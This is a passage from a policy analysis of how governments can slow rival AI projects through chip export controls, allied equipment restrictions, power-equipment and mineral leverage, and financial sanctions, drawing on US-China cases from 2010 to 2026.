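In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China* (2024) reports that the deal followed private talks with the American government in which G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments and switch to American technology. Microsoft said the two companies had signed a binding agreement on security and compliance after consulting the American and Emirati governments. White House adviser Tarun Chhabra later called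 the partnership a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

The demand was clear, and G42 could meet it without giving up its business, since Nvidia's chips were better than Huawei's. Washington could also offer more afterwards. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI, and in July 2026 G42 gained the right to import advanced chips without a licence. That right has a short time limit, which gives the company a reason to keep its promises.

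A similar bargain is harder to offer Malaysian data centres because they would have to give up customers rather than change suppliers, as G42 did. People in the industry told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market (*Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). An inducement would have to replace the income from those customers, for example by bringing in American ones.

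### What the hosts did in reply

Malaysia has mostly chosen to comply. It does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 exporters have needed a permit to re-export American ones. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Malaysian journalists, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that after the November listings, at his ministry's direction, operators were told not to host or serve the seven firms.

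The Malaysian government still knows little about who uses the chips in the country's data centres. Operators have not had to name their customers, and many have promised them confidentiality. A company that provides only the building and power may not know who uses its tenant's machines. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) describes a planned law that would make operators disclose how much electricity they use and how many controlled chips they import. The government does not expect to introduce the bill in parliament until 2027, so it may come after the American deadline of 17 February.

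Johari also wants Washington to share more evidence. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had re-exported chips, and added, "We cannot simply accuse." The American list gave him some reason for caution, because it placed three of the blacklisted firms in Malaysia, while Malaysian officials said that only two were Malaysian.

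Singapore has prosecuted suspected smugglers under its own laws. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers went on to Malaysia. A fraud charge lets Singapore punish deception without enforcing American export rules, but it doesn't apply to a buyer who told the truth.

Singapore also looked into Megaspeed's former chief executive and found no grounds to go further. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips had only passed through Singapore. The authorities are still investigating whether the company broke local law, and they complained that American officials gave them little information or help in 2025. Keeping an American investigation secret to protect it can therefore leave the host country without the information it needs to act.

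The costs to host countries look manageable so far. The bank CIMB estimates that Malaysia's 2027 economic growth could be 0.19 percentage points lower if the restrictions disrupted data centres for six months and postponed a quarter of construction, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Individual firms have more to lose. YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its stock market value in the week the Megaspeed scandal broke. Global Times, citing Bloomberg, adds that lenders are reconsidering loans for data centres that depend on Chinese customers.

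Hosts can also turn to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The White House had noticed the announcement, and BIS had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American rules. As long as Huawei struggles to supply its customers in China, it has few chips to offer abroad. If that changes, hosts will lose much less by refusing American conditions.

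### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment

A supplier country can help a rival make its own chips instead of relying on computing hosted abroad. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuit patterns on advanced chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential chipmaking equipment. If Chinese factories could buy from both, China would eventually need far fewer foreign chips.

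After the United States restricted its own chip toolmakers in October 2022, they had reason to worry that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their Chinese customers. The three governments reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023. The Dutch and Japanese measures that followed apply in principle to many countries and do not name China as their target.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands, under American pressure, does not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China |
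| July 2023 | Japan begins to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands begins to require licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV |
| October 2023 | The United States extends its own rules to some older ASML machines |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over the licensing of those machines |
| April 2025 | The Netherlands adds some measuring and inspection equipment |

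Washington could press its allies because their machines contain American parts and technology. When it widened its rules on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. An ally with its own export controls could therefore decide for itself what its companies may sell. The allies also influenced Washington, whose October 2023 rules added equipment in an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese lists, according to Mondaq.

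The long negotiations gave Chinese buyers ample notice. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, partly because ASML was filling old orders. SMIC could then make advanced chips on deep ultraviolet machines by printing each layer in several passes, which is slower and produces more faulty chips than using extreme ultraviolet machines.

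Dutch and Japanese controls mostly cover particular types of machine, while American rules also forbid sales to particular Chinese factories. A Japanese company may therefore be free to sell a less advanced machine to a factory that its American competitor cannot supply. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, and most of these purchases were legal.

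The other gap is maintenance. China's installed machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. The second Trump administration has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing machines in Chinese plants. Ending this servicing would affect production much sooner than a ban on new sales. But Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan restricted sales and servicing further, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals for its cars.

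### Why allied controls are harder than in the Cold War

The United States and its allies ran a similar system against the Soviet Union from 1949 to 1994. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) met in Paris to agree on which technologies members would withhold. It included Japan and most of NATO, but it operated informally, without a treaty.

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds that as CoCom's restrictions kept expanding, members became less willing to enforce them. Officials who set out to control military goods soon noticed that computers and machine tools also strengthened the Soviet armed forces. At one point American planners argued for controlling even ordinary computers, because using them would teach Soviet engineers how to exploit advanced technology. Today's limits have expanded similarly, starting with advanced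 chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022 and adding high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and rented computing in 2026.

Members also broke the export rules, or failed to notice violations. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. When the United States grew frustrated with lax enforcement, it imposed its rules directly on allied companies, which caused crises within the alliance.

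How much delay CoCom caused is uncertain. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, but he was judging his own programme. Soon afterwards, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The study attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are much better at using such technology, so the same leaks would help them more.

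CoCom's members also saw the Soviet Union as a direct military threat and traded little with it, whereas many of America's current partners fear China less and sell it a great deal. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each member decide for itself what to export. Washington has therefore had to negotiate with a few countries at a time.

These problems matter most over decades. An official trying to slow an AI project needs the coalition to hold for perhaps two or three years. Cheating is also easier to spot because a handful of companies control the most important machines. But equipment controls take years to have much effect, so the official cannot avoid these problems entirely.

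### What allies add

Host countries can add delay quickly. In the example at the start of this section, cutting the share of new chips getting through from half to a tenth would add about three months. The delay would be longer if hosts also closed the accounts through which a Chinese developer already rents chips. American threats alone could produce some of this delay, but only the host's police and customs officers can search warehouses for chips.

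Equipment controls would add almost no delay to a project due to finish within a year, because its chips already exist or will come from factories now running. For a project five or ten years away, the controls may matter more than all the host licences together. Without the controls, China could make its own advanced chips, and no foreign government could stop their delivery.

The target also learns different things from a coalition than from a country acting alone. If the Dutch government gives up sales by the country's most valuable company, Beijing learns that a second government, with less to gain from weakening China, also considers the danger serious, and that waiting for another supplier is less likely to work. Beijing learns less from Malaysia's compliance, which mostly shows how much Malaysia needs American chips. Malaysian ministers have said openly that companies must follow American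 rules to get them.

Allied support for export controls is little evidence of whether Washington would go beyond trade measures. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to control exports, but neither has promised to back an attack on a data centre. Beijing might even conclude that Washington would avoid using force to keep its partners' support.

A coalition also makes it harder to promise that the pressure will be lifted. The United States can offer to license American parts, but it cannot promise that the Dutch government will license the machine that contains them. If the United States wants to offer China equipment in exchange for a halt in training, the Dutch and Japanese governments need to agree to the terms first.

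## Withholding power equipment and raw materials

No outsider can switch off a large country's grid without sabotage, because the power stations, the lines and most of the fuel are inside the country. A foreign government can lawfully withhold only new power equipment, imported fuel, and the materials used in grids, chips and servers. These measures slow a project's expansion but do not affect its current work, because data centres that are already running keep their power.

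Withholding fuel would put little pressure on either main rival, the United States or China. The United States exports natural gas. China imports a lot of gas but uses it to generate only about 3 percent of its electricity. Most of the rest comes from coal, which China mainly mines itself, and from hydroelectric, wind, solar and nuclear power.

### What a one-gigawatt data centre needs

A data centre drawing one gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100 chips. Electricity arrives at high voltage, and transformers lower it in steps to a level that servers can use. Four large transformers might carry the whole site's load. Switchgear, which includes circuit breakers, cuts off any section that develops a fault. Batteries keep the servers on until backup generators start. A developer that can't get enough power from the grid may build its own plant. Two of the largest gas turbines and a steam turbine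 would be enough.

| Equipment | Time from order to delivery | Main foreign sources for American buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | About 2.5 years on average, sometimes 4 or 5 | Mexico, Canada, South Korea |
| Step-up transformers, for a site's own power plant | More than 3 years | Mexico, Canada, South Korea |
| High-voltage circuit breakers and other switchgear | About 2.4 years for the breakers | Mexico, South-East Asia, Europe, China |
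| Large gas turbines | More than 5 years | Germany, Japan |
| Small gas turbines | 18 to 36 months, longer at some makers | Europe, Japan |
| Batteries | Usually months | China |

The average wait for a transformer comes from the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). Waits for step-up transformers and breakers have grown since 2023, according to Balaraman's French-language Reuters report, *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel*. The turbine figures are from The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Brokers cited in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* doubt that equipment is so scarce and blame the waits on buyers' purchasing habits. If they are right, a buyer that lost one supplier could find another fairly easily.

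### American and Chinese exposure

A cut in equipment would hurt an American project more. American factories met only 20 percent of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. Most of the imports come from friendly countries. But imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, which cites Bloomberg. China also supplied over 40 percent of American battery imports and nearly 30 percent of some types of transformer and switchgear.

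Transformers from Mexico or South Korea may contain Chinese materials. Transformer cores need a type of electrical steel that only one company makes in the United States, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*, so American factories can't quickly replace foreign ones. Chinese companies also make 70 to 90 percent of essential grid components such as inverters, batteries and control systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026).

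A similar ban would do little harm to a Chinese project. China is the world's largest producer of electrical equipment, and it had about 3,900 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, roughly three times as much as the United States. Goldman Sachs estimated that year that China would have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, more than three times the demand it expected from all the world's data centres.

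The United States, Germany and Japan could refuse to sell China large gas turbines, which Chinese companies have struggled to match. But a Chinese data centre can run on other kinds of power, so the refusal would barely delay it. The refusal would also cost the sellers little. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the American manufacturer has a backlog of 116 gigawatts and is taking reservations for 2031. GE Vernova could therefore sell a Chinese customer's turbine to somebody else. Because the sellers would lose so little money, Beijing would learn little about American resolve.

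China's weak point is chipmaking materials. Its factories buy most of their advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid used to print circuits, from Japan. Photoresist spoils after several months to a year, so factories can't stockpile several years' supply. A Japanese export ban could therefore reduce China's production of advanced chips fairly soon, although it wouldn't affect chips that Chinese developers already have.

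### One missing transformer

Suppose an American developer is due to open a data centre in three months and is waiting for its last transformer from a Chinese factory when China bans the sale. A replacement ordered that day would arrive about 26 months late, based on the average wait of 128 weeks that POWER Magazine gives for 2025. The developer might get one sooner by refurbishing an old transformer or paying another customer for its place in a South Korean factory's queue. The table's assumptions are that these would arrive three and nine months late respectively, that the project has a year of work left when the site is due to open, and that methods improve threefold a year even while chips stand idle.

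| Replacement | How late it arrives | Delay if it feeds a quarter of the chips | Delay if it feeds all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare already in storage | On time | None | None |
| Refurbished unit | 3 months | 0.4 months | 1.5 months |
| South Korean unit | 9 months | 1.6 months | 5.2 months |
| New order at the average wait | 26 months | 1.8 months | 19 months |

If the transformer powers only a quarter of the chips, the project can finish in about ten months on the others, so waiting 26 months for the transformer is hardly worse than waiting nine. The ban causes a long delay only if the whole project depends on one transformer and the developer has no alternative. A developer with several data centres could also move the work to another site.

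Developers already use these alternatives because of the general shortage. Crusoe, which is building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Texas, is refurbishing transformers from closed power plants, according to ServerNews' *Развитие ИИ в США теперь зависит от электрооборудования из Китая*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Other companies buy factory slots before choosing a site, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). But a spare bought for one site may not work at another, because American utilities use more than 80,000 types of transformer, by RMI's count.

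A ban does most damage just before delivery. If China announced it two years ahead, American buyers would have time to order elsewhere.

### Chinese controls on minerals

China has more leverage over the materials in chips and servers. Gallium goes into power electronics and the lasers that send data through optical fibres, and germanium goes into the fibres themselves. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into strong magnets for hard drives, cooling fans and the precise motors in chipmaking machines. China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite in 2025, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The Climate Leadership Council puts China's share of permanent magnets at 94 percent in 2024.

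| Date | Chinese measure | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter reviews for graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | In force |
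| October 2025 | Controls on more rare earths, refining equipment, batteries and some foreign products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The 2024 ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies imported the metals through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). The April 2025 controls had a faster effect. Magnet shipments to the United States fell sharply, and some American factories had to interrupt production within a couple of months.

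These controls can also affect power equipment that China doesn't make. The April list includes yttrium, which turbine makers use in heat-resistant coatings. Beijing could slow gas turbine production in the United States, Germany and Japan by refusing export licences for yttrium.

Beijing can apply pressure without refusing a licence. In 2025, foreign companies faced growing delays and demands for sensitive data when they applied for Chinese minerals, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025). A chipmaker that has to explain how it will use a metal may reveal its production plans to a government that wants to help its competitors.

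### The October 2025 rules

On 9 October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to re-export many products made with Chinese rare earths. The rule covered any product in which those rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. A Dutch company selling a $200 million chipmaking machine to Taiwan would have needed a Chinese licence if the machine contained at least $200,000 worth of these materials.

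Under one clause, Chinese officials would decide case by case on exports for AI research with potential military uses, and on exports for making logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment and materials to produce them. This would have let Beijing supply one chipmaker and refuse another, or hold up an application until a foreign government made a concession. Other parts of the package covered lithium batteries and artificial graphite for their anodes, according to Xinhua's Turkish-language report *Çin İhracat Kontrol Önlemlerini Askıya Aldı*.

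President Trump responded by threatening a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi then met in South Korea, and on 7 November China suspended the October rules for a year. The clause on foreign products was due to take effect in December, so nobody knows how well China could have enforced it.

In return, the United States shelved the 100 percent tariff, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), and suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China therefore gained a good deal from the threat. But Trump refused to sell it Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and no American AI developer had to slow down.

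### The pauses of November 2026

China has since extended both suspensions by about two months. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension of the October rules until 10 January, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. It also extended its suspension of an export ban on 16 American companies and organisations (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

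The decision on gallium and germanium was a better test of Chinese intentions, because it came after Washington had limited the renting of advanced chips abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said the American limits violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. The mineral ban would have returned automatically on 28 November, but on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension until 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that general licensing rules and the prohibition on sales to American military users remain in force.

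Chinese researchers describe the extension as patience rather than acceptance. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure goes further. Both suspensions cover December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida. The American tariff truce expires on 10 January, 17 days before the mineral suspension, so Beijing can see what Washington does about tariffs before deciding on gallium. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, which will make an agreement harder.

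### The cut in supplies to Japan in 2010

The best-known earlier case suggests what a longer cut-off might do. On 7 September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Later that month, traders reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September, and shipments resumed in November.

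Beijing denied that it had ordered an embargo, and some researchers who later studied trade data doubt that exports stopped completely. China had also cut its export quota for all countries in July, so it is hard to tell how much of any fall in shipments to Japan was due to an embargo. Japan gave way within days of the first reports, too soon for its factories to have run out, so if rare earths influenced the decision at all, they did so mainly through fear of a shortage.

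Rare earth prices rose steeply over the following year. Neodymium oxide, which is used in magnets, went from an average of about $19 a kilogram in 2009 to about $340 in the third quarter of 2011, then fell back below $100 by 2013. Japanese magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium, the most expensive ingredient, and glass companies recycled their polishing powder. Smugglers took some rare earths out of China, and by 2011 foreign demand had fallen so far that exporters didn't use up their quota.

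Japan also paid for new supplies. In 2011, a state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Over roughly a decade, Japan reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 to about 60 percent. China's share of world mining fell from about 97 percent in 2010 to about 70 in 2024. But China still refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, because new mines often sent their ore to Chinese plants, so it could use the same leverage again in 2025.

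A price rise like the one in 2011 would add little to an AI developer's costs. A hard drive with 10 grams of neodymium oxide in its magnets would cost about $3 more to make. Only a physical shortage could delay a data centre, and an AI company can usually outbid a maker of cars or headphones for whatever is available.

### Delay and the cost to the sender's exporters

Even a severe mineral ban would take time to affect an American project. Chipmakers have stockpiles of minerals, and their machines keep working until they need a part that nobody can supply. If a ban eventually halved the flow of new chips, the developer in the earlier example of a leaky chip ban would still finish less than two months late. A longer shortage that stopped the production of chipmaking machines could cause longer delays, but mainly for projects with several years left to run.

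Chinese developers rent and buy many of the same Nvidia chips, so a ban that stopped Taiwan from making those chips would cut their supply too. Beijing could try to avoid this by restricting only materials for data centres in the United States, but suppliers could resell those materials once they had left China.

The cost to Chinese exporters depends on the product. China exported only about half a billion dollars' worth of rare earths in 2024, not counting magnets, so it could stop those exports for years without losing much income. A ban on batteries would signal more resolve, because American buyers spent about $15 billion on Chinese lithium batteries that year. The factories would lose those sales immediately, and their owners would probably complain to Beijing.

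A rare-earth ban hurts China more later if it persuades customers to find other suppliers. This gives Beijing a reason to threaten more often than it acts. But each threat also gives buyers time to prepare, which takes very little money for some metals. The United States uses about 20 tonnes of raw gallium a year. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost $20 million, far less than the chips in a single large data centre.

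## Financial sanctions and investment restrictions

An AI project needs money to pay for its chips, power and staff. A foreign government can try to cut off that money by freezing the developer's assets, forbidding its own citizens to invest, or threatening the banks that handle the developer's payments. But money is easier to replace than chips or electrical transformers, because the developer can use funds from any source, including its own government.

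### What each instrument stops

| Instrument | What it stops | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | Nearly all business with Americans, and payments through American banks | Raise and spend money at home |
| Securities ban | American purchases of its traded shares and bonds | Sell them to other investors, buy American goods |
| Outbound investment rule | American stakes in private companies across a whole industry | Raise money from other investors |
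| Secondary sanctions | Foreign banks' dealings with the developer | Use a bank that needs no dollars |

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main list of blocked persons, known as the SDN list. Americans must freeze any property they hold for a company on the list and may not do business with it. The same applies to any company at least half owned by blocked persons. A freeze also reaches far beyond the United States, because most international dollar payments pass through American banks, which must stop any that involve a blocked company. For example, a Malaysian data centre that billed a blocked developer in dollars would not be paid.

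An asset freeze would harm an AI developer more than the Entity List would, because a freeze also covers services. American companies would have to stop renting the developer computing power or selling it software subscriptions. According to Steptoe, Treasury Secretary Bessent warned in July 2026 that the United States could still impose such sanctions on Chinese developers of open models to deter distillation.

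Securities bans are much narrower. Since 2021 the Treasury has kept a list of Chinese defence and surveillance companies whose traded shares and bonds Americans may not buy. It added SenseTime, which develops facial recognition, on 10 December 2021, a week before the company's shares were due to start trading in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and started trading on 30 December, 13 days late. It raised about $740 million, close to the $767 million maximum it had originally hoped for.

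Secondary sanctions threaten third parties, usually banks that need an account in New York to make dollar payments. In 2012 the Treasury barred American banks from holding accounts for China's Bank of Kunlun, which had handled payments for sanctioned Iranian banks. Kunlun kept serving Iran for years because it had no American accounts left to lose. Beijing could likewise assign an AI project's foreign payments to a small bank that does no other dollar business.

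### The American outbound investment rules

The American programme took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, including in Hong Kong and Macau. The rules prohibit some deals and allow others but require the investor to report them to the Treasury. For AI, which rule applies depends on what a system is for or how much computing power its developer used to train it.

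| Tier | Purpose of the system | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Military use, government intelligence, mass surveillance | More than 10^25, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences |
| Notifiable | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, control of robots | More than 10^23 |
| Outside the programme | Anything else | 10^23 or fewer |

The prohibition threshold was too high to catch some of the best Chinese models. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter used. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. An American fund could have invested in a company whose largest training run was that size, as long as the resulting model had no forbidden purpose and the fund notified the Treasury.

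The programme initially rested on a presidential order, but in December 2025 Congress gave it a firmer legal basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the programme, extended it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and set a deadline of 13 March 2027 for new rules, according to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. It also gave the Treasury $150 million a year for two years for the programme, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025). Congress left the technical thresholds to the Treasury.

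In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop the AI thresholds because, it said, "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Under its draft, Americans could not invest in a private Chinese company that develops any AI system, whatever its size or purpose. A firm that sold a shopping assistant built on someone else's model would count as a developer, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). An investor who broke the rule could face a fine of twice the value of the deal and an order to sell the stake. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December, and the 2025 rules apply in the meantime.

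National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that the draft rule keeps certain exceptions for public securities. An American barred from a start-up's private funding round could therefore buy its shares once they trade in Hong Kong. Washington would also need a securities ban to prevent that.

### The trade-secret sanctions of October 2026

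On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The act became law in January 2023 and requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens American security or the economy. The government had used it only once before, in February 2026, against a network around a Russian broker of hacking tools (National Law Review, *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*).

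The case began with Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

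The sanctions fell on these companies and funds:

- Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up that Ding founded in 2023;
- MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture firm that backs young technology companies;
- MiraclePlus's first and second yuan funds;
- Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan, another MiraclePlus affiliate.

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the penalties for the two funds and the third affiliate. Americans must freeze the entities' property and may not deal with them, except to import goods. American banks may not lend any of them more than $10 million in 12 months, or handle their payments and currency exchanges. Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. OFAC put them on a separate "menu-based" list, for which the government chooses among the penalties in the law. Businesses have until 19 January 2027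 to wind down certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested and says the sanctions came without warning. A penalty without a prior demand gives the target no chance to comply, so it mainly serves to warn other investors. The sanctions will probably have almost no effect on frontier AI, because Zhisuan made software to help others train models and the two sanctioned funds hold yuan. AgiBot, a robot maker that MiraclePlus backed, may have more trouble if it lists in Hong Kong, since banks will want to know how much of it the funds own.

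### What sanctions did to Russian companies

Good evidence on how financial sanctions affect individual companies comes from Russia. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema studied companies that the United States and the European Union sanctioned over Ukraine from 2014, along with companies linked to sanctioned owners. They compared these companies' accounts before and after the sanctions with those of similar unsanctioned Russian companies. This helps to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the falling oil price, which hurt both groups.

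The 2017 working paper *Measuring Smartness* estimates that the average sanctioned company lost about a third of its revenue and staff, and more than half of its asset value, relative to its peers. These figures may overstate the harm to Russia as a whole, because some of the lost customers and workers probably went to those peers.

In *The Sword and the Shield* (2020), Ahn and Ludema found that companies the Russian government considered strategic did better under sanctions than other sanctioned companies. They attribute this to the government protecting those companies at its own expense. Beijing would probably treat a leading AI developer as strategic, so a Chinese laboratory should lose less than the average sanctioned Russian company. Most of the cost would then fall on the Chinese treasury, which can afford to support a handful of laboratories.

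### American money before and after the rules

American investors took part in 401 deals to fund Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, according to Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of all investment in Chinese AI companies in that period. The Americans contributed only part of that sum, which includes other investors' money.

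Most of this investment had stopped before the rules took effect. According to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of the value of Chinese venture investment in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Funds that raise dollars accounted for nearly 14 percent of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1 percent by early 2025. Money.bg's *Китай ще блокира американския капитал за своите AI пионери* (2026), which gives no source, puts the American share of start-up funding at more than 20 percent before 2018 and under 2 percent by early 2025.

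The rules explain part of the fall, because many funds left after President Biden announced them in August 2023 but before they took effect. But the retreat had begun years earlier. Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies in 2021 frightened investors, and a dispute over audits made it harder for Chinese companies to list in New York. Venture investment in China from all sources fell for three years in a row, to $48.9 billion in 2024, according to PitchBook data in CNBC's *DeepSeek AI cranks open the spigots on Chinese venture capital*.

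Some American investment continued after January 2025. National Law Review reports that the Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, although these covered chips and quantum technology as well as AI. Nobody knows how many investors dropped a deal instead of reporting it.

Beijing has since restricted American investment too. In early 2026 regulators told several companies, including the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*. They acted after the American company Meta paid more than $2 billion for Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. A further American ban would therefore block investment that China already restricts.

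### Who pays for Chinese AI now

The Chinese state has replaced much of the foreign venture money. Wang reports that state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and within a year it added a venture fund of 100 billion yuan. However, Money.bg reports that about half of the capital in government guidance funds goes unused because the requirements are so strict.

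Some developers have wealthy parent companies. Alibaba pays for its Qwen models out of its other businesses, and DeepSeek relied for years on its founder's hedge fund. Others have sold shares in Hong Kong, where Zhipu and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million in January 2026. The United States had put Zhipu on the Entity List a year earlier.

Chinese developers still have less money than American ones. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that 13 large Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than they earned in the first half of the year. Rhodium expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips rather than frontier laboratories, which leaves the laboratories dependent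 on the stock market.

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, thinks these limits could matter more in the long run than the shortage of chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a *New York Times* article. Shanghai's index of technology shares had fallen 43 percent since late July. But the problem Wright describes is that Chinese models earn less than they cost. Washington cannot make that problem much worse by withdrawing American investment, because so little remains. It could do more by discouraging customers from buying Chinese AI services.

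### If DeepSeek lost its foreign investors

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan in its first round. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of that himself. The national AI fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026) reports that a second round of about 100 billion yuan was close to completion in October and would bring the total to 150 billion yuan, or about $22 billion.

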